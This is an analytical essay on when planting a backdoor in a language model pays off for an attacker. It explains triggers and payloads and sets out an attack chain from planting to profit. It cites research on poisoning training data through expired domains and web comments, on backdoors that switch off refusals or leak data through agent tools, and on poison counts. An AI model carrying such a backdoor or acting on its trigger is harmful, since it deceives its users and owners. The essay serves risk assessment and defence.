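# When does planting a backdoor in a language model pay off for an attacker?

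## What a backdoor is and what must go right for the attacker

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that an attacker hides in the model and that appears only when a certain condition, the trigger, is present. Otherwise the model works as its users expect. A language model produces text by running its input through a very large set of numbers, called weights. Developers set the weights by training the model on many examples, adjusting the weights slightly each time so that the output comes closer to the example. An attacker can plant a backdoor by influencing the examples or the weights.

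*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) traces the first backdoor to a 2017 experiment in which stickers on pictures of stop signs made an image classifier misread them. Backdoors in language models came later and can produce more elaborate behaviour. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, describes some that switch off a model's refusals and others that make it write vulnerable code. Researchers in the field now agree that planting a backdoor is possible. Whether the attacker benefits depends largely on what happens after it is planted.

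### One example, and the terms that go with it

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a harmless example. A small model learns to answer questions about capital cities. Users often include a guess, so the training examples contain guesses too, and the model learns to give the right answer regardless. A user who asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito gets the answer Lima. Now suppose an attacker controls a fraction of the training examples. The attacker adds an unusual phrase to the question in each of those examples and makes the answer agree with the user's guess, even when the guess is wrong. After training, the model still answers Lima to nearly everyone, but it confirms Quito when the question includes the phrase.

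The phrase is the trigger, though a topic, a writing style or a date can also be one. The payload is whatever the model does once the trigger is present, in this case agreeing with the wrong guess. The backdoor is this conditional behaviour, stored in the model's weights. The attacker plants it by data poisoning, which means placing chosen examples in a model's training data to change its behaviour.

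Backdoors and data poisoning overlap, but either can occur without the other. An attacker can poison data without using a trigger, for instance to tilt all of a model's answers on political subjects. And an attacker who holds the weights can install a backdoor without adding anything to anyone else's data. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) call this second route model poisoning in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a glossary and classification of attacks from the US standards institute NIST. In data poisoning, the victim trains the model, and the attacker only has to get examples into the training data. Model poisoning requires the attacker to do the training or editing and then persuade someone to use the finished model. Fendley and colleagues complain that researchers use "poisoning" for both, which makes it easy to misjudge how practical an attack is.

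The NIST glossary adds that the trigger must be rare in normal use, which matters a good deal for the economics. If the capital-city model reacted to a common word, it would often confirm wrong answers, and its owner would soon replace it. But a rare trigger seldom appears by chance, so somebody has to supply it.

A backdoor must also be planted by an attacker. Models pick up bad shortcuts by themselves, such as linking cows to grassy backgrounds, and Reese and colleagues found that these accidental weaknesses can look much like planted ones. A model that always gets one category wrong may have a backdoor or may just be poorly trained. This ambiguity was a problem throughout the IARPA programme, because detectors kept flagging ordinary errors.

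### How researchers score a backdoor

Two numbers describe how well a backdoor works. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) gives them in their usual form:

attack success rate = triggered test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted ÷ all triggered test inputs

clean accuracy = untriggered test inputs that the model answers correctly ÷ all untriggered test inputs

In Khilar's experiments, a working backdoor has an attack success rate near 1.00, while clean accuracy stays at about 0.88. That accuracy is good enough for the attacker because it matches the model's score without a backdoor, and the model only has to perform as well as its owner expects. For tasks with no single right answer, such as summarising or conversation, researchers use another score for quality on ordinary inputs.

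A backdoor needs both a high attack success rate and high clean accuracy. If the attack success rate is low, the trigger usually fails. If clean accuracy is poor, the model performs badly in ordinary tests, and either nobody adopts it or the owner investigates and finds the cause. Improving one can also worsen the other. Fendley and colleagues report that poisoning a larger share of the data raises attack success, up to a point of diminishing returns, but usually lowers clean accuracy slightly, by one or two per cent on average.

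Clean accuracy can still miss a backdoor that goes off when it should not. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), a study of models that hand over a user's data through their tools, therefore counts false activations as well. Its tests used 1,000 triggered queries and 5,000 general ones for each configuration. Attack success exceeded 94% everywhere, and scores on a standard conversation test fell by less than 1%. The payload appeared on between 0.1% and 1.2% of the general queries, depending on the model and the trigger. That sounds negligible, but at 0.1% a service answering a million ordinary requests a day would misfire a thousand times a day, and any of those misfires could lead someone to the backdoor. (Real traffic may of course contain fewer accidental matches than the test set did, or more.)

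Backdoors differ in how exactly the input must match the trigger. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models to switch from English to German at a trigger. The models mostly ignored phrases that merely resembled it. But Microsoft, in research published in February 2026 alongside a backdoor scanner, found that partial or corrupted copies of a trigger often worked, and that in some models a single fragment was enough. These results need not conflict, since a similar phrase is not the same as a damaged copy of the trigger, and how the attacker trains the backdoor probably matters too. A backdoor that responds to inexact triggers is more likely to work if the trigger reaches the model altered, but testers are also more likely to set it off by accident.

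For agents, which are models that act through tools such as a command line or an email account, *BackdoorAgent* (2026) also measures whether the agent still completes the user's task when the trigger is present. An agent that secretly copies a file attracts less attention if it then finishes the task than if it crashes.

### Four attacks that people confuse with backdoors

People use "backdoor", or similar terms, for several attacks that work differently and take different amounts of money or effort. The table compares them with a trained-in backdoor.

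| Attack | What the attacker changes | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained-in backdoor | The model's weights, directly or through its training data | Someone with influence over the data, the training or the finished weights |
| Malware in a model file | Program code stored with the weights | Someone who builds or repackages the file |
| Altered chat template | The script that formats each conversation for the model | Someone who repackages and republishes the model |
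| Prompt injection | Text that the model reads while working | Someone who can get text into a web page, email or document that the model will read |
| Jailbreak | The request itself | The model's own user |

Malware is the easiest to distinguish from a backdoor. Microsoft separates tampering with a model's code from tampering with its weights. Malicious code in a model file can run on the victim's computer as soon as someone loads the file, so the attack does not depend on anything the model has learned. Reese and colleagues note that the malicious files found on a model hub, a public site for downloading models, were of this type and did not rely on hidden triggers. Those files show that criminals will use model hubs to spread malware, but they are not evidence that trained-in backdoors are worth an attacker's effort.

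An altered chat template comes much closer to a trained-in backdoor. The template is a small script, shipped with the model, that marks who wrote which part of a conversation before the model processes it. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) changed that script so that it inserts hidden instructions whenever a trigger appears. To the user, this looks just like a trained-in backdoor, with a trigger and a payload, and Fogel and colleagues call it a backdoor, but the model's weights are unchanged. Installing a clean copy of the template removes the problem, whereas a trained-in backdoor stays until someone retrains or replaces the model. The attacker also needs no training data or training run. In a comparison of attack routes, Fogel and colleagues rate altered templates and direct prompt injection as low-cost, but not poisoning during training.

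Prompt injection leaves the model's weights unchanged. Vassilev and colleagues attribute the weakness to how applications combine untrusted text and trusted instructions in a single input. In the capital-city example, an attacker might leave an instruction on a web page telling any model that reads it to confirm the user's guess. This works only if the model reads the page and follows the instruction. The attacker can rewrite the instruction the next day with almost no effort, but could not do the same with a backdoor in a model that has already been released.

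A jailbreak is a user's attempt to get round a model's restrictions, typically to obtain an answer the model would otherwise refuse. The user is the attacker, and again the weights don't change. A backdoor can also lift restrictions. Souly and colleagues trained a model to refuse harmful requests normally but comply when a trigger accompanied them. This is a backdoor because someone prepared it during training. A phrase that has the same effect on a model nobody tampered with is a jailbreak, even if the two look identical from outside.

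### The chain from planting to profit

An attacker who wants to earn something from a trained-in backdoor needs a whole series of things to go right.

1. Planting: the attacker gets poisoned examples into a training set, or alters the weights, and the model learns the behaviour.
2. Survival: the behaviour outlasts later training. Developers usually train a model further after the first long phase, and a company that downloads one may adapt it to its own work.
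3. Deployment: someone puts that particular model to use, in a setting where the payload matters.
4. Trigger: the trigger reaches the deployed model, whether the attacker sends it or somebody else supplies it unknowingly.
5. Action: the model carries out the payload, and no permission check or human reviewer blocks the result.
6. Value: the attacker gets something worth having out of it before anyone finds the backdoor and withdraws the model.

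For a single intended victim, the chance that the attack succeeds is the product of the chances at each step, given that the earlier steps succeeded. Suppose, for illustration, that planting, survival and action each have a 90% chance, the trigger and the value each have a 50% chance, and the victim has a 5% chance of deploying the model. The attack then succeeds about 0.9% of the time. Making the payload completely reliable raises that only to about 1.0%, while doubling the chance of deployment raises it to about 1.8%. If the attacker does not care who the victims are, the number of users replaces the chance that one victim deploys the model, so a popular model can make up for low chances at other steps. In either case, the expected takings must still exceed the costs.

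Published experiments cover some steps in this chain much more thoroughly than others. Researchers measure the attack success rate only on inputs to which they have added the trigger. A rate of 97% therefore means that, once the backdoor has been planted, the model takes the attacker's intended action on 97% of inputs containing the trigger. It doesn't measure how often the trigger would reach a model in use.

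Most experiments measure only one or two of the links, usually planting and action. No one seems to have counted this directly, but the review by Fendley and colleagues strongly supports it. It covers 65 papers on poisoning language models and sorts their measurements under six headings: attack success, clean performance, the amount of poisoned data needed, persistence, whether the poisoned examples carry correct labels, and stealth. Persistence relates to survival, and stealth relates to how long the attacker has before discovery. Only 23 of the papers address whether the behaviour survives further fine-tuning. None of the headings covers how many people adopt the model or what the attacker gains. Testing a wider range of attacks does not fill the gap. *On the Privacy of LLMs* builds on a benchmark with more than 200 experimental settings, but its two measures are still attack success and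 clean accuracy.

The experiments by Souly and colleagues are a good case because they are unusually large and the researchers are frank about their limits. In the main series, they trained 72 models from scratch with a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish. They chose gibberish because they could measure it during the first phase of training without extra steps. That is sensible for a study of planting, but few attackers could make money from such a backdoor. Souly and colleagues also state that they do not demonstrate a complete attack, since they did not test whether the backdoors survive realistic later training.

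Deployment is harder still to study. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (2026), the imagined attacker releases a model without knowing who will use it or for what. To represent that unknown use, the researchers tested the models on a dataset that had not been used to plant the backdoor. One of the triggers still worked at least 97% of the time on all four models, with false activations at or below 2.5%. The researchers conclude that the threat to unknown later uses is practical. Their test shows that the backdoor carries over to unfamiliar material, which an attacker would need, but it cannot show whether anyone would have chosen this model from the many available.

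Researchers have good reason to stop where they do, since releasing a harmful model to see who installs it would be indefensible. Evidence on the later links therefore has to come mostly from real incidents, and there is little of it. Reese and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that most publicly known cases of poisoned models were academic demonstrations or fairly simple attempts, and that hidden triggers were not appearing in the wild. They had also run the programme's detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. But they warned that detectors that examine weights, one of the two main families, are much less effective on large models, so a search that finds nothing is weaker evidence than it might seem.

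## When a computer crime makes money

Real cases of backdoored models are scarce, so the best evidence on the later steps of the attack comes from other computer crimes, whose costs and takings researchers have studied for years. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) ask why most people online seem to come to no harm in a given year, although many of them follow insecure practices that an attacker could exploit. They argue that somebody who attacks in bulk needs a method that is profitable on average, and many methods that would work on a particular victim are not. For example, knowing the name of a person's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the names are worth.

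A successful backdoor experiment is like that one opened account: it leaves open whether the method would pay on average.

### The condition for profit

Herley (2014), in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, divides the work of a criminal who wants money into three tasks: choosing whom to attack, attacking successfully, and turning the resulting access into money, which is called monetisation. The crime pays only if

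average gain per attempt > average cost per attempt

The gain is an average over all attempts, including the failures. The cost includes finding suitable victims, carrying out the attack and turning it into money. In an invented example, a criminal attacks 1,000 companies at a cost of $60 each and gets $5,000 from each of ten. The average gain is $50 per attempt, $10 less than the cost, so the criminal loses $10,000 overall even though each success brings in $5,000.

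Setting up an attack costs something, even when software automates most of the work. Herley argues that if any attack were free, criminals would aim it at everyone all the time, and spam would crowd out all other internet traffic. A script that finds dozens of victims today also may not find dozens more tomorrow.

A backdoor that meets this condition may still not be worth planting. A criminal has limited time and money and will presumably spend them where they earn most, so the backdoor also has to earn more than a phishing campaign or a prompt injection that takes the same effort.

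### Reaching everyone or finding the right victim

An attack is scalable if its cost grows much more slowly than the number of people attacked. Doubling that number adds only slightly to the cost of a scalable attack but roughly doubles the cost of a non-scalable one. Bulk phishing emails and self-spreading viruses are scalable. Researching an executive before writing to her is not, and neither is the "stuck in London" fraud, in which the criminal poses as a stranded friend and has to keep up the conversation. Herley points out that only a minority of attack types are scalable. Those that are tend to be conspicuous, because a message sent to millions alerts defenders and attracts rival criminals.

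A backdoor can have features of both scalable and non-scalable attacks. Planting it in a model costs the attacker the same whether a thousand people use the model or a million. But if the attacker has to arrange the trigger separately for each victim, the total cost rises with the number of victims, and the attack is not scalable even if the other steps are cheap.

An attacker who spends effort on each victim needs to pick viable targets, meaning those on which the attack would work and bring in more than it costs. Profitability is not written on the door, so the attacker has to go by some visible sign, such as a company's size or line of business. How good must the sign be? When viable targets are rare, Bayes's theorem gives approximately

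chance that a target with the sign is viable ≈ share of all targets that are viable × (how common the sign is among viable targets ÷ how common it is among the rest)

In Herley's example, 1 target in 10,000 is viable and the attacker needs 1 attempt in 20 to succeed. The ratio in brackets must then be 1/20 divided by 1/10,000, or 500, which means the sign must be 500 times as common among viable targets as among the others. In a population of a million companies, 100 would be viable. If 50 of those show the sign, the attacker can mistakenly attack only about 950 of the other 999,900, so the sign must appear in fewer than one in a thousand of them.

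Few tests are that good. By the figures Herley cites, a mammogram flags 94% of cancers and 6.5% of healthy cases, a ratio of about 14.5. Reaching that level took decades of work and millions of examples. A criminal with a new kind of attack has no such examples and must find some victims before learning how to recognize others. The attacker can insist on a stricter sign, but will then also miss most of the viable targets. In another of Herley's examples, 1 target in 100,000 is viable and 1 attempt in 10 must succeed. With the imperfect sign in that example, the attacker passes over more than 99% of the viable targets.

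A viable target for a backdoor must run the affected model, use it where the payload matters, and have something the attacker can sell or extort. Outsiders may not even be able to tell whether a target runs the model. An attacker can avoid searching for targets by releasing a backdoored model to the public and waiting for victims to adopt it, but then earns only what an average user is worth from each victim, on average.

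The alternative is to target people who are worth much more than average. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), Herley argues that this requires value to be both visible and very concentrated. An attacker who spends effort on each victim can attack fewer people, so each one has to bring in more. Wealth is concentrated enough. By Herley's figure, fewer than 2% of people in the United States have more than the average, because a few large fortunes pull the average up. A targeted attacker should therefore ignore nearly everybody.

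### Access is not money

Stolen bank passwords are hard to turn into cash because banks can reverse most transfers when they discover a fraud. The thief therefore needs a money mule, a person who accepts the transfer, often unwittingly, and sends the money on in a way that nobody can reverse. Each mule can handle one or two transfers before the bank starts to cancel them. Herley concludes that the supply of mules limits this kind of theft, and that stealing more passwords would not help much. This would also explain anecdotal reports that sellers ask only fractions of a penny on the dollar for stolen credentials.

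Other assets were worth even less. A network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners $2.7 million, and the most detailed study Herley found estimated the revenue of all spammers at tens of millions of dollars a year. Criminals could sell access to infected computers in developed countries for about $100 to $180 per thousand.

These figures are old and predate the rise of ransomware, in which criminals encrypt a victim's files and charge for their return. Herley mentioned it only as a possible strategy, but it has since become one of the most popular. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to three things: the expected profit per victim is high, the attack works on almost any computer that stores data, and tools for collecting the ransom are readily available. The victim is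 also the buyer, so the criminal doesn't have to find a market for the files. Ransomware shows that criminals can solve the problem of monetisation, and that a crime can grow quickly when they do.

Carlini and colleagues sum up the economics in a simple formula:

value = (profit per exploit × number of people affected) − cost of finding the weakness and developing the exploit

The formula explains why criminals have preferred to write exploits, which are working methods of taking advantage of a weakness, for widely used software. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each affected user brings in $1. An exploit for a program with 10 million users costs $200,000 to develop and makes a profit of $9.8 million. An exploit for a program with 10,000 users costs $20,000 and loses $10,000, because it reaches a thousandth as many users but still costs a tenth as much to develop.

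Most backdoor payloads that researchers have built give the attacker access, data or influence, which the attacker must still find a way to sell. If a payload gets a ransomware gang into a company, the gang can collect money using its existing methods. But the gang has other ways to get in, so it has little reason to pay more for a backdoor than for those.

### Why criminals stay with methods that work

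If attackers weigh costs in this way, they should be slow to adopt anything new. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, turned that idea into predictions and tested them. Their attacker pays most of the cost of a new exploit before earning anything from it. Meanwhile the old exploit goes on earning, though less each month as owners repair their systems. The attacker puts off developing the new one as long as

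C ÷ (r × N) > [δ ÷ (λ + δ)] × Δθ

Here C is the cost of the new exploit, r is the revenue per system, and N is the number of systems. λ is the rate at which owners repair them, and δ is the rate at which the attacker discounts future income. Δθ is the extra share of systems the new exploit would open up. A second exploit for the same version of the same program opens up no new systems, so Δθ is zero and the attacker never has a reason to introduce it. The model therefore predicts that mass attackers will use one exploit per software version, prefer weaknesses that are easy to exploit, and wait at least about 100 days between new exploits.

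Allodi and colleagues studied about two million attack signatures, the traces by which security software recognises an attack. The security company Symantec had recorded them on more than a million computers over up to three years. The researchers compared pairs of successive attacks on similar systems and found that the later attack usually used the same weakness as the earlier one. Among attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20% still relied on the same exploits. Attackers also favoured weaknesses that were easy to exploit and rarely used two exploits against one version of a program. The clearest exception involved Internet Explorer 7, where the second exploit was nearly a copy of the first and so took almost no work to make.

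The data for server software do not clearly fit this pattern, because the difference between attacks on new versions and attacks on new weaknesses in the same version was too small to be sure of. Allodi and colleagues acknowledge that a shortage of skilled exploit writers could produce a similar pattern even if attackers were not averse to work. The data date from 2013 or earlier and describe mass attackers, so they are a poor guide to how a patient group with one target would behave.

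Even so, Δθ is useful for thinking about backdoors. A criminal has reason to pay for a backdoor only if it lets them reach victims they couldn't reach with existing methods, or reach victims more cheaply. They can already reach a company whose staff fall for phishing emails.

News coverage gives a different impression of criminals. Collier and Clayton (2022), in *A “sophisticated attack”?*, observe that reports call almost every cybercrime a “sophisticated attack”, and that incentives favour describing quite ordinary events this way. Criminals' conversations with one another are probably a better source. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, collected 97,895 AI-related threads posted on underground forums from November 2022 to December 2025, and read about 3,200 of them closely.

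Hughes and colleagues found that the forums' members rarely invent new techniques. Academics, security companies and governments discover most new classes of weakness, while the members reuse ready-made scripts and are inventive mainly about business models. Apart from some minor talk of badly built websites, the researchers saw no discussion of practical ways to exploit companies' use of language models. They warn that an attack's success in the laboratory doesn't imply criminal use, and compare AI attacks with Rowhammer, a technique for corrupting a computer's memory that researchers know well but criminals rarely use.

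Some forum members did try something close to data poisoning, though without a trigger. They wanted chatbots to recommend their brands, so they spread material on sites that the chatbots draw on. One member said he owned more than 30% of the sources a chatbot used to answer questions about a niche subject. He said this had not yet brought him any traffic, so he had no income from his influence over the answers.

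The study could miss some successful methods, since organised gangs and state hackers don't plan their work on open forums, and people with a profitable secret have good reason to keep quiet. Hughes and colleagues answer that successful methods have usually led to guides and services for sale, and they saw none. In the University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, they warn of a more immediate danger, that companies and the public are adopting poorly secured AI systems that criminals could attack "with little effort or skill". If they are right, a criminal interested in AI has easier options than planting a backdoor.

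Hughes and colleagues use a six-stage account to explain why some cybercrimes grow while most ideas for them fail. The account comes from *Silicon den* (Anderson, Clayton and colleagues, 2021), which treats cybercriminals as entrepreneurs. The table applies the six stages to backdoors.

| Stage | What it could mean for a backdoor |
|---|---|
| Preconditions | People download models, and train on data, from sources they cannot check |
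| Barriers to entry | The attacker needs skill and influence over the data or the weights |
| Pathways to scale | One popular model carries the backdoor to many users |
| Bottlenecks | The trigger has to reach victims, and the result has to become money |
| Weak or absent defenders | Detectors struggle with large models, though owners can replace a suspect one |
| Saturation | Rivals attack the same users, or users stop trusting unknown models |

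The preconditions for a backdoor business already exist. The bottlenecks seem most likely to stall it, much as the limited supply of money mules held back password theft.

Lack of finance makes this worse. On the blog Light Blue Touchpaper, the researchers behind the six stages note that a criminal gang cannot raise venture capital and must pay for new ideas out of its profits. They compare this to running a technology start-up with "the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall". Poisoned training data may earn nothing until a developer has trained a model on it, released the model and found users. Few gangs could afford to wait that long when a phishing campaign might pay within days.

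### Putting a price on the chain

The chain from planting to profit can now go into Herley's condition. Take the five links before the money: planting, survival, deployment, trigger and action. Give each a 50% chance, a number invented for the arithmetic. The chance that all five hold is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.03125

or about 3%. If each attempt costs $10,000 (also invented), a success has to bring in $320,000, after the costs of monetisation, for the attacker to break even. If the attacker manages to monetise only half of the successes, the figure rises to $640,000.

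Perfecting any one link doubles the chance, to about 6%, and halves the prize that the attacker needs.

The calculation is different for an attacker who wants many victims, because the backdoor has to be planted and survive only once for all of them. With the same invented probabilities, three attempts in four produce no working backdoor and earn nothing. Suppose an attempt succeeds and the model has 10,000 users. Deployment, trigger and action each halve the number, which leaves 1,250 victims. If the payload gives control of an ordinary computer, the attacker could sell that control for $225 in total, at the top price Herley quotes of $180 per thousand machines. A model with 10 million users would bring in $225,000. Prices have no doubt changed, and a company's computer should be worth far more than a home user's. But a mass backdoor needs either an enormous number of users or a much better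 way of making money from each.

### One very valuable victim

Judged by average gain alone, a 3% chance of success is enough if the prize is large. When a victim is worth $10 million to the attacker, each attempt gains more than $300,000 on average and costs $10,000. Targeted attackers already choose banks over households for the same reason.

The attacker still has to find such victims and pay for the failed attempts. At these odds, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has a 73% chance of failing every time, and needs 22 attempts for a better-than-even chance of at least one success. Those attempts would cost $220,000, which a gang funded by its own profits may not have. The attacker must also find 22 targets of that value for whom each link really has a 50% chance of succeeding. The chance that a particular bank deploys a particular model may be closer to zero. As Florêncio and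 Herley warn, a profitable scenario is easy to describe, but the attack has to make money in expectation.

A victim worth $10 million also attracts attackers who use other methods. If using a stolen password costs the same $10,000 and has a 10% chance of success, the backdoor is the worse choice even though it would make a profit.

The objection is much stronger when the attacker knows the victim well. An attacker who knows which model a company will install, and has a reliable way to send it the trigger, can treat those two links as nearly certain. If the three remaining links each have a 50% chance of success, the whole attack has a 12.5% chance, and the break-even prize falls to $80,000. A backdoor might well be worthwhile for such an attacker, or for one who wants secrets or disruption and does not need the attack to pay for itself.

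### Cheaper attacks with AI

The other objection is that AI is making all these costs fall. Carlini and colleagues argued in 2025 that language models would let criminals attack little-used software that had never been worth a human's time. They had a model examine 200 browser extensions with fewer than 1,000 users each, for $270 in total. It reported 54 possible weaknesses, of which 19 were real and three were serious. AI can also raise the profit from each victim. Language models found more than 600 passwords in half a million emails from the energy company Enron, at a cost of about $60 to $100. An ordinary scanning tool found just over 300 for $1.50. One model also worked out that an employee was having an affair, which a criminal could use for blackmail, although searching all the emails this way would have cost several thousand dollars.

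Those prices were already falling, and the paper's caution about what models could do is out of date. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (1 December 2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations to reassess their risk. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two AI models had just solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute, which had no deliberately planted flaw.

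Criminals are using the cheaper tools too. A week earlier, the NCSC had warned of "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI agents, according to *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026), on the news site CyberScoop. Attackers were combining security-testing software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The security company CrowdStrike described one case in which an attacker gave an agent only basic instructions, and within 90 minutes it had found and exploited a weakness at a healthcare organisation in Argentina.

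The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses attackers exploited with these tools were new, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks it had seen. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency as saying that the tools offered "no new capability" beyond what a typical attacker could already get. Attackers had become faster and more persistent at exploiting old weaknesses, and could do so at lower cost, as we would expect of people who want to avoid extra work. The forum study ended before the rise in AI-driven attacks, so its finding that AI had changed little by 2025 no longer holds in general, but its finding that criminals seldom invent techniques fits the new evidence well.

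Lower costs make a backdoor more attractive relative to other attacks only if they benefit the backdoor more. Suppose AI cuts the cost of the invented attempt above from $10,000 to $1,000. The break-even prize falls from $320,000 to $32,000, but the chance of success is still 3%. If phishing and password theft have also become ten times cheaper, the attacker's order of preference is the same as before.

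AI could help more with the steps that currently take effort for each victim. An agent might work out which companies use a given model, or search stolen documents for whatever is worth most. Cheaper attempts also relax Herley's requirement that the attacker have a good sign of which targets are viable. If 1 target in 10,000 is viable and one success covers the cost of 10,000 attempts, the attacker can attack everyone without any such sign. These savings would again help other attacks, but they may help backdoors more, because finding the right victim is such a large part of their difficulty.

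Easier targets may also become scarcer. Johnson reports that Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, compares the coming years to a forest fire that does widespread damage but clears away the brush. If organisations respond by repairing their old weaknesses, attackers will earn less from the methods they now prefer, and in Allodi and colleagues' model, developing new ones then becomes profitable.

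## What planting a backdoor costs and whether it survives training

An attacker can plant a backdoor during pretraining, during fine-tuning or after a model is released. Pretraining is the long first phase, in which the model learns from an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web. An attacker can put poisoned text where developers will collect it. Fine-tuning is a shorter phase of training on examples of the behaviour the developer wants, and an attacker can try to get poisoned examples into that data. After release, an attacker can add a backdoor to an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download and alter, and offer the altered copy to others.

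| Way in | Price | Delay | Certainty | Control over which product is affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public web | Little per page, but perhaps hundreds of thousands of pages | Probably many months, until a developer has collected the text and trained and released a model | Low | Almost none |
| Fine-tuning data | About $100 of computing, plus whatever access costs | Until the next fine-tuning run | High if the examples get in and little training follows | Good, since the attacker knows whose data it is |
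| Altered open-weight model | One fine-tuning run, plus the effort of attracting users | None for the planting, then a wait for downloads | Complete in the released file, much lower once a company has trained it further | The attacker picks the model but not who adopts it |

Researchers have measured costs and success rates but not delays, so the delay column is a rough judgement. A backdoor planted early must also survive more training.

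### Getting text into the training data

Until 2023, most papers on data poisoning assumed that the attacker could change the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes how an attacker could do it. Publishers of large collections of captioned images often release only a list of web addresses, and anyone who trains on the collection downloads the images from there. Some of the addresses are on expired domains, and whoever buys one of these domains controls what later downloaders receive from it. For $60, the researchers could have controlled 0.01% of the images in either of two popular collections. They bought six domains for each of ten collections, served no images from them, and over six months recorded more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

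They also checked two collections for signs that somebody had already done this, and found none. One domain had a new owner and different images, but the owner was a speculator who served advertisements. Almost any criminal could have afforded the attack for years, so price is unlikely to have held attackers back. Six of the collections have since adopted checks that would expose a swapped image.

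For text, the researchers pointed to Wikipedia, whose regular snapshots can preserve a malicious edit even if moderators undo it minutes later. But *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in one recent training collection.

### How much poison a model needs

A low price per page helps the attacker only if the attack needs few enough pages. Earlier experiments measured poison as a share of the training data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) mostly used 0.1%, which is a billion poisoned tokens (words or pieces of words) for a model trained on a trillion. If an attack needs a fixed share of the data, its cost grows as each new generation of models trains on more.

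Souly and colleagues found that it need not. Their 72 models ranged from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, or individual weights. The largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant the backdoor, while 100 were not. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so for the largest model the share was

(250 × 1,680) ÷ 260 billion = 420,000 ÷ 260 billion ≈ 0.00016%

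*TARE* (2026), a study of defences, reproduced the result in a different set-up. The backdoor reached full strength at 250 documents, and adding more, up to 5,000, did not strengthen it. The paper also calculates that if a filter removes a share p of the poisoned documents, the attacker has to supply 1 ÷ (1 − p) times as many. A filter that catches 90% raises the requirement from 250 to 2,500, and one that catches 99% raises it to 25,000. This is a serious obstacle only if each document costs the attacker something.

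Neither of Souly and colleagues' pretraining payloads, gibberish and a change of language, earns money. Gibberish might suit a saboteur or, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, a publisher who wants to stop chatbots from using its pages. A thief needs the model to do something more specific, which seems to take far more poisoned data. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports an attempt to teach agents a harmful action through pretraining data. With 250 poisoned documents, attack success was zero after fine-tuning in models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, it was 20% at the end of training, counting an attack as successful if any of 32 tries worked. For the smallest model, 0.1% is more than 300 times as much poisoned data as 250 documents.

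Each of those settings was run only once, so the exact percentages might change with repetition. But the zeros are consistent across model sizes, and they are the best evidence so far on a payload that a criminal would want. Such payloads may still need a constant number of documents, but that number would be much higher, and nobody seems to have established it.

### From a web page to a training set

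Graf and colleagues estimated how often a comment posted on someone else's web page would end up in a developer's training data. They worked with saved pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use, and divided the process into three stages.

1. The page must accept comments. Of 181,857 pages, 3.4% had a comment section.
2. The comment must survive when software strips the page down to plain text. This happened 71.9% of the time.
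3. The resulting document must pass the developer's filters for language and quality. Only 5.5% did.

Multiplying these gives

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the training data. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million pages, which allows for a lower rate than they measured, and think automated commenting could cover that many. Most of these pages have no comment section, so the attacker would post far fewer comments than the number of pages tried.

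In other respects the estimate probably makes the attack look easier than it is. The researchers posted nothing on real sites, so they did not measure how many comments a site's spam defences would block. They tested only one developer's filters, and other developers' may be stricter. The target of 250 comments may also be too low. It comes from Souly and colleagues' experiments, which used documents averaging 1,680 tokens, most of them largely gibberish, whereas the comments averaged 37.5 words. Together, 250 comments would contain fewer than 10,000 words, and the experiments do not show that so little text would plant a backdoor.

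An attacker cannot poison documents by buying advertisements on other people's pages, however much they spend. A browser fetches advertisements after it has loaded the page, so their text never appears in the copy that Common Crawl stores. Even a crawler that waits for advertisements to load finds them in separate frames and images, so their words do not reach the page's plain text.

Graf and colleagues trained five models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text poisoned to favour one company over a rival. The poisoned text contained no trigger, but some businesses might pay for such a bias. When 0.1% of the training text was poisoned, the largest model's preference for the favoured company rose by 19 percentage points. After instruction training, a form of fine-tuning that teaches a model to answer requests, the increase was only 2.6 points. The smallest model kept about 40% of the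 effect, while the two largest kept less than 15%. If this trend continues in commercial models, which are many times larger, very little of the effect would reach customers, but five small models are weak evidence about large ones.

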